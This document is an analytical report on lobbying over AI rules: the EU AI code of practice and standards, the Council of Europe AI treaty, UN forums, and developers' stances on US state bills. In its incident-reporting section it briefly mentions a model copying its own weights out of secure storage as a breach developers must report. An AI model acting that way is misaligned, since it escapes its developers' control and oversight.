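The first draft of the code already called for independent experts to test models before release, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports. The Act does not require this, so Google had some basis for complaining that the code went further than the law. Google argued that compulsory third-party risk assessments could expose trade secrets and cause bottlenecks, and said it preferred "independent testing". Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models and wanted the code to accept alternatives such as bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws).

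On the other side, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called for compulsory assessments. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers. They would have exempted a developer only if it searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor.

The final code requires outside evaluators to test a model before release, with two exceptions. One is for models at least as safe as a model that has already met the code's conditions. The other is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, or four weeks, the period Soder and Oueslati had proposed. This match would be strong evidence of their influence if the detailed measures in the third draft lacked the second exception, but weak evidence if they already included it.

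Google may have had more effect on what outside evaluators examine. The third draft's commitment covered "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final requirement covers only the evaluations. An evaluator tests the model but doesn't have to review the developer's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. This is close to Google's stated preference for testing, except that the testing is compulsory.

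Microsoft had the word "non-restrictive" replaced with "adequate", but adequate access under the code is broad and can include data on a model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. The code also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and bars developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission.

Google and Microsoft both complained about six-monthly reports. Microsoft wanted to replace them with updates whenever a model's risks changed significantly. The final code requires a new assessment every 12 months and whenever there is reason to doubt the framework, so the companies got part of what they asked for. Google said the performance indicators would distract from safety work, and Microsoft objected to promising a set percentage of engineers' hours. The chairs dropped the indicators in the third draft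 and said they would not bring them back.

Twelve trade associations called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step and said its reporting duties were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's association, said the final code was simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the Act. Bitkom was still asking for less paperwork, so its praise is fairly good evidence that the text had changed in the industry's favor.

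The third draft committed signatories not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks. The final code instead lists non-retaliation as one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture". Neither company requested this change in its short paper, so its origin is unclear. EU whistleblower law applies separately, which limits the change's practical effect.

**Incident reporting.** The commitment to report serious incidents hardly changed between the third draft and the final code, and neither paper objected to it. Three of the four deadlines (two, 10 and 15 days) match the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, so the drafters probably took them from there.

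The fourth deadline gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Developers must report even if nobody is hurt and they only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit this wording much more easily than California's definition of a critical safety incident.

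The code also requires much more information than California does. The first report must describe the chain of events and the model's part in it. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. The AI Office must treat the reports as confidential, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether companies file them.

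A nonprofit representative who took part said lobbying was fiercest on copyright. Google asked that the duty to check datasets obtained from others be limited to "reasonable efforts", and the third draft used those words. The timing is evidence that Google influenced the draft, but the shared wording adds little because the phrase is so common in legal texts. The German papers also cover only part of the companies' lobbying, which included longer submissions and private meetings.

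### The charge of privileged access

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants in the process "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right by headcount, since the AI Office invited just over 30 companies to the developers' workshops and about 350 other organisations took part. But a participant who could talk to the chairs in a small workshop had a better chance of changing the text than one who could only vote for questions.

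In June 2025, shortly before the code was finished, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made the more serious accusation that the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year, which makes the claim more credible, but the article doesn't date the meetings or name the companies that saw the draft. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat the concern, but their work cites this article and shares an author with it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

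According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's announcement *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offers dedicated workshops to model developers.

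The Commission had a better defence in the Act, which gives developers the leading role in drawing up the code and other groups a supporting one. So legislators had already decided that access would be unequal. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Commission included civil society without being obliged to.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The lead contractor, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model developers. The paying members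 of the third contractor, the think tank CEPS, included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, according to insiders, but did not write the code. The consultation and first two drafts drew 1,117 submissions, so a summary could have affected which points the chairs noticed. The campaigners did not show that any summary was slanted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

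Governments also put pressure on the Commission. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the code. Some civil society groups considered leaving in protest, and Reporters Without Borders left. Others stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them, although they knew their presence helped legitimise it.

### Who signed, and who enforces the code

Because the code is voluntary, a developer can threaten not to sign, so the code's strictness depends partly on how demanding developers expect the AI Office to be with those that refuse. Suppose signing would cost a developer €10 million a year and proving compliance another way would cost €14 million. The drafters could add up to €4 million of duties before refusal became cheaper. If the developer expected the AI Office to accept an alternative costing €9 million, the drafters would have to remove duties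 to get its signature.

Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU strengthened big companies' threat not to sign by treating their signatures as the measure of the code's success. They note that the Commission could have adopted the code, or a stricter version, without those signatures. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters had to give companies "enough to get them to sign" without giving them everything.

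By mid-2026, 24 model providers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) reports that Google signed while warning about copyright, trade secrets and slow approvals.

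Meta refused to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati say it announced this in February 2025, five months before the final text, so the final wording can't have prompted the decision. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, reports that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, which would make the announcement a bargaining position. Companies also had competitive reasons to sign or refuse.

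The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. It has had these powers for four months, which is too short to judge how well enforcement works.

Staffing is one reason for doubt. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, but their work also covered subjects such as robotics and AI for social good. The experts who led the drafting wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earned base salaries of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

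The wording also leaves developers considerable discretion. Under the code, they often have to choose "appropriate" or "state of the art" measures and justify the choice. A regulator with few technical specialists may struggle to show that a developer chose badly.

### Who writes the technical standards

Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, provide the detail for high-risk systems. Their members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which has five working groups.

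CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles. It added others whom colleagues had described as members in posts, and a few from sources such as conference biographies, for a total of 143 names.

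| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Of the people Corporate Europe Observatory identified, 78 (55%) came from companies or consultancies. It couldn't confirm every membership, and the Commission said that more than 200 experts were involved. If the list missed 57 people, none of them from industry, the industry share would fall to 39%. Consultants may also be more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. But the Commission acknowledged that industry made up the majority, so the main finding is probably right.

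The figures give less support to the idea that American technology companies dominate the committee by numbers. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones, and civil society had roughly as many members. Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

Large companies gain more from the voting system. In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and try to reach consensus. National delegations then vote on the drafts and make the strategic decisions, following positions agreed in committees at home. A company can join the national body in every EU country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, and later realising they all had the same line manager.

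Industry is heavily represented on the national committees too. It holds more than half the seats on France's AI committee, where civil society has 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members come from industry. Britain, which still takes part in European standards work despite leaving the EU, has two civil society members on its committee of 89.

Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They have to present the position agreed in the country they represent, so they can't simply vote for what Microsoft wants, but they can influence that position beforehand. One committee member said that a delegate can also abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

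EU law gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to take part in setting standards through four accredited organisations. The organisations receive some EU funding but have no vote. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers, can argue for a clause in a working group, but must then persuade national delegations to support the clause.

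Participation costs money and takes a lot of time. Companies and other organisations pay membership fees to national bodies, and experts usually cover their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi of the ETUC described attending meetings and consolidating feedback as a full-time job. An expert from another nonprofit waited nine months to get access to the documents. Corporate Europe Observatory does not quantify these costs. A multinational can spread them over many products and markets, while a small group may have one person for the whole process.

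### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The committee often starts from existing international standards. More than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled texts from the international organisations ISO and IEC. Six of the seven such international standards with a named editor had one from a company. Groups accredited in Europe have no automatic right to attend the international meetings, so they can miss the early drafting.

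ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI systems, shows both the value and the limits of that head start. A Microsoft employee had edited the international version and was also the European committee's editor on the subject. According to an expert on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the standard.

Other members objected that the standard covers how an organisation manages itself, while the AI Act regulates products. The two texts also define risk differently. The ISO definition covers risks to an organisation's objectives, so a company could weigh harm to people's rights against lost profit, while the Act's definition covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission confirmed that the standard did not fit the Act on this point.

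The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what matched European law and changing the rest. The companies therefore did not get the standard adopted unchanged, despite their numbers and control of the first draft. The Act gave their opponents a fixed text to cite, and the Commission has to approve the final standards.

But the dispute delayed work on that standard by more than a year. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, and by mid-2026 Gardhouse and colleagues expected them only in the last quarter of that year. Legislators cited the lack of standards as a reason to postpone the Act's high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Most of these duties now start in December 2027 and the rest in August 2028.

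Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame the Omnibus largely on lobbying, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying over EU technology rules in 2025. But legislators also had a practical reason for the delay, because companies would have struggled to comply with duties that nobody had yet spelled out.

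Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed the European work to keep standard-setting at the global level. They offered no document proving this. If the standards organisations fail to deliver the standards, the Commission can write binding "common specifications" itself, which limits how much a company could gain from further delay.

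## Treaty talks and who is admitted to them

In Europe's standards committees, trade unions can argue for a clause but not vote on it. Treaty talks also have *access rules*, which determine who may attend, see drafts, speak or propose wording. These rules largely decide which methods advocates can use.

### What each permission is worth

Usually only governments can adopt a treaty's wording. Everyone else depends on some combination of four permissions.

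| Permission | What advocates can do with it | What remains possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observer status | Attend, meet delegates, form a caucus | Lobby ministries at home, campaign in public |
| Sight of drafts | Offer new wording for a particular clause | Argue for general principles, or wait for a leak |
| Right to speak | Put an objection to all governments at once | Ask a friendly delegate to raise it |
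| Place in the drafting group | Answer objections while delegates are still choosing words | Brief delegates beforehand and comment on the next draft |

The right to speak at treaty talks can be nearly useless to a group that doesn't also see drafts early. Suppose a group needs two days to check a draft with its members, one day to write an amendment and three to find a government that will propose it. If it receives the draft the night before the plenary (the meeting of all participants), it can complain about a clause but is unlikely to get it changed.

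Closed negotiating sessions are less of an obstacle to advocates if someone inside tells them what happens, as friendly officials did at the International Criminal Court talks. Governments that dislike a forum's rules can also start another forum, as the states that wanted a landmine ban did. Advocates at the Council of Europe's talks on AI had no one reporting to them from inside and no alternative forum.

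### How the Council of Europe closed its drafting group

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether AI needed a treaty. Only member states could take decisions, but companies, academics and civil society groups could speak, submit papers and join working groups, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on seven interviews with people close to the talks. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), by three civil society authors, reports that civil society observers took part in every meeting for two years. The committee's final report, in December 2021, recommended that a treaty cover the development and use of AI by both public bodies and private companies.

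A new committee began work on the treaty in 2022. It circulated a first text, the "zero draft", and by early September governments, companies and civil society groups had sent comments. The United States then asked for a drafting group open only to states that might sign. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the Americans wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee never formally agreed to the proposal, but that the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded it in the minutes as a decision.

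In January 2023 the excluded observers asked the committee to reconsider. The committee declined, treating the drafting group as already decided, according to the official record quoted in De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI*.

Officials told Hoxtell that a smaller group would work faster and that delegates would speak more candidly, since positions had been leaking. The European Commission at first wanted to admit civil society, but it gave way after some EU governments sided with the United States and Britain. According to Verfassungsblog, the Council of Europe had welcomed civil society when it updated its privacy convention, but for AI it followed the more closed precedent of its 2001 cybercrime convention.

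Outside the drafting group, 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry could still attend the plenaries. Any other organisation needed the consent of every member state to join the plenaries. The drafting group's papers were classified, so representatives couldn't show them to their own members. The committee sent out drafts for comment but allowed so little time that civil society groups often repeated their comments aloud in the plenary to make sure governments had noticed them. De Capitani expected these groups to have less than 24 hours with the revised text before the final plenary in March 2024.

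Advocates turned to publicity, and in January 2023 Statewatch published the zero draft and the comments on it, showing outsiders which governments wanted the treaty to cover companies. The committee released a revised draft in February. The leak may have hastened the release, but Switzerland had already requested publication when it commented on the draft.

Civil society observers also issued public statements. Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) urged governments to treat the 2021 report as a baseline. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (July 2023) asked for public impact assessments, criteria for banning unacceptable systems, independent oversight and no blanket exemption for national security. Groups that can't see the clauses under discussion can't be much more specific than this about what a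 treaty should contain.

Outsiders could see the text weaken in the drafts that became public. De Capitani found that the zero draft's article on prohibited AI practices was missing from the December 2023 version. In several other articles of that version, governments were considering a promise to "seek to ensure" a result, which is weaker than a promise to ensure it.

### The fight over private companies

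The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on governments' use of AI, including work that contractors do for them. Congress had not given the Biden administration authority to promise more. Canada, Japan, Israel and Britain also wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with an option for governments to exempt them.

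The two sides reached a stalemate in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States and its allies threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. The campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and ECNL organised an open letter to ask governments to cover the public and private sectors equally. More than 90 other organisations and academics joined them, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

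The final treaty, adopted in May 2024, applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government must address the risks, either by applying the treaty's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The Dutch government database Overheid.nl reproduces the declarations so far in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway chose to apply the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act.

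The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) unanimously called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty in full to companies. Under the compromise, advocates can still lobby each government over its declaration, and they will often have better access to their own parliament than they had to the drafting group.

The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but by October nobody else had. The United States signed in 2024, but Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. European governments weakened the treaty partly to win over the United States, which will probably not be bound by it.

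### Exclusion or bargaining power?

The treaty's weaker coverage of companies seems to predate the closed drafting group. An open committee had recommended covering companies, but according to Statewatch, the zero draft already covered only the public sector, and civil society groups had been able to comment on it before the closed group started work. The treaty the closed group produced lets governments treat companies differently from the public sector, but it is somewhat stronger on this point than the zero draft because governments must at least address the risks from companies.

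The Commission was also in the drafting group, negotiating for 27 countries, and it failed to get companies covered by default. Campaigners could have added arguments, but they could not have threatened to withhold a signature.

On national security, by contrast, the United States and civil society were on the same side. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on national security uses of AI. EU governments had not authorised the Commission to agree to this, and the treaty exempts national security. On both issues, a major party came to the talks with a limit it could not exceed, and the others settled for what that party could accept.

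Companies were also shut out of the drafting group, but they did well anyway because governments inside it already held positions that suited them. Hoxtell reports that companies said little in the talks and that their attendance fell considerably after a July 2023 draft, since they could see that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them.

The United States therefore probably had enough bargaining power to secure much the same rule on companies in an open process. Secrecy could have made the American position easier to hold by sparing officials from defending it in public. But the press had reported the position by January 2023, and the United States kept to it for another year.

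Excluding civil society groups from the drafting group more plausibly affected clauses on which no government had a fixed limit. Even from outside, they obtained a duty to assess AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and wording that exempt security activities are understood to respect international human rights law. The treaty's explanatory report mentions environmental assessments, which the EU had openly supported. With a place in the drafting group, civil society groups might have kept more of the article on prohibited practices. The drafting group's papers could settle whether their absence mattered. It made little difference if a government refused to sign a treaty with that article, but it may have mattered a great deal if delegates dropped the article over a drafting problem that an expert could have fixed.

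### Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. They also advise governments to refuse voluntary agreements with the companies and keep people with conflicts of interest out of tobacco policy.

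The guidelines rest on the premise that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. Governments had good evidence for this, because internal documents released through American lawsuits showed that companies had worked to undermine the WHO's tobacco programme. Article 10 of the convention still has governments require manufacturers to disclose the contents and emissions of their products, but the companies don't help decide how regulators use that information.

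Supporters of a similar rule for AI can point to how few companies control the technology. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) reports a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that concentrated AI capacity raises concerns about "possible regulatory capture". The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) asked the UN to stop grouping civil society with other "non-state stakeholders", because these groups do not have equal power or access. The separate workshops for model developers during the drafting of the EU's code are an example of that difference.

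The main objection is that officials need the companies' expertise. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked the UN to let industry take part "on equal footing with governments", so that experience of building and deploying AI would inform the talks. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for tobacco. A regulator can buy cigarettes and test them, but only the developer can see how it trained a model or what the model does inside the company before release. An official may not know enough to ask for the right test result. AI also has many beneficial uses, and some developers have supported binding rules, as two did in Illinois.

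The need for expertise justifies hearing from companies, but not giving them equal standing with governments when the wording is decided. Negotiators could require developers to answer technical questions in public sessions, publish a record of every other contact with them, and keep them out of drafting.

Even this milder rule would have to define the industry. A broad definition might exclude campaign groups that take developers' money, such as Public First, while a narrow one would let companies work through organisations they fund. Copying the tobacco guidelines in full would also mean refusing voluntary agreements, which make up a large share of existing AI safety norms.

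Such a rule would probably have changed little inside the Council of Europe talks, where companies hardly needed to lobby. It could have mattered more in national capitals, where governments decided what to ask for.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance admitted far more people, but they had no treaty to negotiate. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Advocates had tried to influence its rules that spring. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) objected to holding the first session in New York because of the risks that civil society from the Global Majority (roughly, the developing world) would face there. It also opposed using the Dialogue for outcomes negotiated between governments, arguing that this would duplicate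 other UN work.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 1,000 organisations from outside government. According to Aneja and Gupta (2026) in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the United States was absent or on the margins. The next session is in New York in May 2027, which makes venue a problem again, and civil society networks have asked the UN to help participants get visas.

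Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Aneja and Gupta report that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa. According to a UN announcement carried by IT-Online, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop, use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

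The outcome document was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. An advocate therefore had to persuade only two diplomats, not 163 delegations, to include a point, but the summary is not binding.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked for prohibitions, a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing AI, cooperation on gaps in liability law, and a statement that international human rights law already applies to AI. UN ODET lists four areas of emerging agreement, which do not include precaution or liability. They do include human rights, but in softer terms, as something that "must be considered" throughout AI's life cycle. Capacity-building, the governments' first priority, features in two of the four areas. Safety, which most other groups ranked first, has no area of its own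 apart from the protection of children.

This doesn't prove that the co-chairs ignored the submissions, because they were looking for agreement and governments disagreed about much of what civil society wanted. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in human rights law. According to the post, access to the technology was the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Any accurate summary of what these governments agreed on would have favoured capacity-building, however many submissions put safety first.

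The format also limited what advocates could do. Before the session, the EU had asked for more time for mixed sessions and less for plenary speeches, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. Afterwards, the five coalitions still complained that they had few opportunities to engage directly with governments. Aneja and Gupta want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and recommendations. That would improve access, but the Dialogue still could not make its recommendations binding.

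### The AI for Good Global Commission

The AI for Good Global Commission was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications, set it up to bring technology executives together with heads of state, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The commission's co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The more than 40 founding members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE.

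*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that civil society and academics were missing from the Commission's membership. More than 30 organisations protested in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), though they wrote more cautiously of an "apparent absence of meaningful" representation and, later, of civil society's "limited presence". They asked for places on the Commission and a permanent channel for civil society's advice.

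The ITU describes the membership differently. The AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* lists civil society among the groups it brings together, and the Commission's home page says new members will widen the range of perspectives. If campaigners or academics join, the letter may be part of the reason, but the ITU could also have planned to add them from the start.

The Commission can't make rules, but it issues "calls to action", and one of its subjects is how much intervention responsible AI development requires. Its members could therefore influence whether governments think new rules are necessary, long before anyone drafts them. It is modelled on a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010. Stokel-Walker notes that a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of that commission's advocacy, which suggests that such bodies have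 limited power over results.

Campaigners may have more wording to contest in the ITU's technical work. The ITU's summit that week hosted the launch of an international project to build a testing system for AI models, based on a standard the ITU adopted in March 2025. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the project. The tests could influence which models governments and customers accept as safe, and the people who write them will have to settle details that the Commission can leave vague.

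## How rivalry between AI companies changes lobbying

A safety test that one AI developer already runs may take a competitor months of work to adopt. Companies in the same industry therefore often disagree about a proposed rule, and some ask for regulation. Advocates can find allies among these companies, but have to consider what those allies expect to gain.

### How a rule can be profitable

*Raising rivals' costs* means gaining from a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals’ Costs*, modelled a market with one dominant company and many small competitors. When the small companies' costs rise, they supply less at any given price. Some of their customers turn to the dominant company, which can then charge more. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, explain that this strategy is more credible than selling at a loss to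 drive competitors out, because the company can gain immediately, even if its competitors stay in the market.

If a company's sales stay the same, the effect of a rule on its profit is:

change in profit = sales × (rise in market price − rise in the company's average cost)

The company gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost.

Suppose a law makes every AI developer buy outside evaluations that cost $30 million a year. Customers regard all models as interchangeable and pay $10 per unit of use. Several developers shut down because of the new cost, and the price rises to $11.

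| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold per year | 100 million | 10 million |
| Rise in average cost | $0.30 | $3.00 |
| Rise in price | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Change in yearly profit | +$70 million | −$20 million |

If the price had risen by $4, even the small developer would have gained $10 million.

The evaluations are a fixed cost that doesn't grow with sales, so developers have little reason to raise prices unless a competitor leaves the market. If nobody leaves, each developer loses $30 million. If the law exempts small developers, the large one pays $30 million and probably gets nothing in return.

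But an exemption doesn't stop a large developer from gaining an advantage over rivals of its own size. If it already buys such evaluations, the law costs it nothing extra, while a large rival that doesn't buy them has to spend $30 million.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described the politics of such rules in a 1983 article, using the example of American states that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close, so they had a financial reason to support the same politicians without ever having to meet the Baptists.

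Yandle predicts that the details of a rule will favour the companies that profit from it. The Sunday laws restricted legal sales, which suited the bootleggers much better than a successful campaign against drinking would have. But a rule isn't bad just because somebody profits from it. To find out whether an alliance has distorted a text, a researcher has to look for clauses that help the company without serving the campaigners' aim.

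The comparison is harder to apply to AI companies because one company can have both roles. Its founders may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also expect a safety law to hurt their competitors.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The best-known case of a company supporting limits on its own product is DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half, and later agreed to phase them out completely.

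| Date | DuPont's position | Its work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Promises to stop production if credible evidence shows harm | Research under way |
| Around 1980 | Helps to found an industry alliance against further regulation | Cuts research back, as candidates cost much more than CFCs |
| September 1986 | Supports an international limit | Expands research again; nothing ready to sell |
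| 4 March 1988 | Rejects a request from three senators to stop production | Development continues |
| 24 March 1988 | Announces a phase-out | Development speeds up |
| 1990–91 | Supports a global phase-out | Opens its first large plant for a main substitute |

Historians disagree about DuPont's motives. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a chance to profit from regulation. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while substitutes would sell for several times as much and few companies could make them. Customers would not switch while CFCs remained cheap, so only regulation could create a market for the substitutes.

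Edward Parson's 2003 history of the ozone negotiations gives less weight to this motive. In 1986 DuPont had no substitute ready to sell and no secure lead over competitors such as Britain's ICI. But it had reason to fear that the United States would restrict American producers alone, as it had done with spray cans in 1978. An international limit would also bind European producers.

The events of March 1988 support Parson's view. A company planning to profit from a ban would have had little reason to turn down the senators. DuPont reversed its position nine days after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning. The profit motive better explains what DuPont did later, because once it had invested in substitutes, it stood to lose money if governments let its competitors keep selling CFCs.

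The limits themselves could also be profitable, because capping supply raises the price. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimated that CFC producers could make billions of dollars in extra profit, and Congress began taxing the chemicals in 1990.

Some of the details favoured the producers, as Yandle's account predicts. The 1987 treaty didn't restrict HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to the ozone layer, and governments later gave producers decades to phase them out. Another group of substitutes, HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments didn't agree to reduce them until 2016. The ozone campaigners still got a phase-out of CFCs, probably sooner than they would have if the largest producer had kept fighting.

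### Who supported which AI bill

AI developers have no substitute product to sell, but some already follow safety practices that a law would impose on their competitors. Developers have taken different positions on the main state bills, and those positions have changed over time.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Both opposed |
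| California SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept other frameworks instead | Their trade association opposed it unless amended |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Criticised the first version, welcomed the signed law | Welcomed the signed law | Industry groups opposed it |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 (liability shield) | Opposed | Supported, then disavowed the shield | Not prominent in the dispute |
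| Illinois SB 315, 2026 (audits) | Supported | Supported | Not prominent in the dispute |
| Massachusetts Senate text, 2026 (frequent evaluations) | Supported | Opposed | Google opposed |

Fortune (2024) reported that much of the industry found SB 1047 too burdensome. Anthropic was critical at first, and in July 2024 it asked legislators to bar the state from suing developers over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators narrowed that power, and in August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI remained opposed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. Elon Musk, who owned the competing developer xAI, supported the bill.

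Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after amendments brought the bill close to its final form. By then the bill had lost its audit requirement and most of its penalties. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named as a supporter in its summary. The committee listed two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as outright opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

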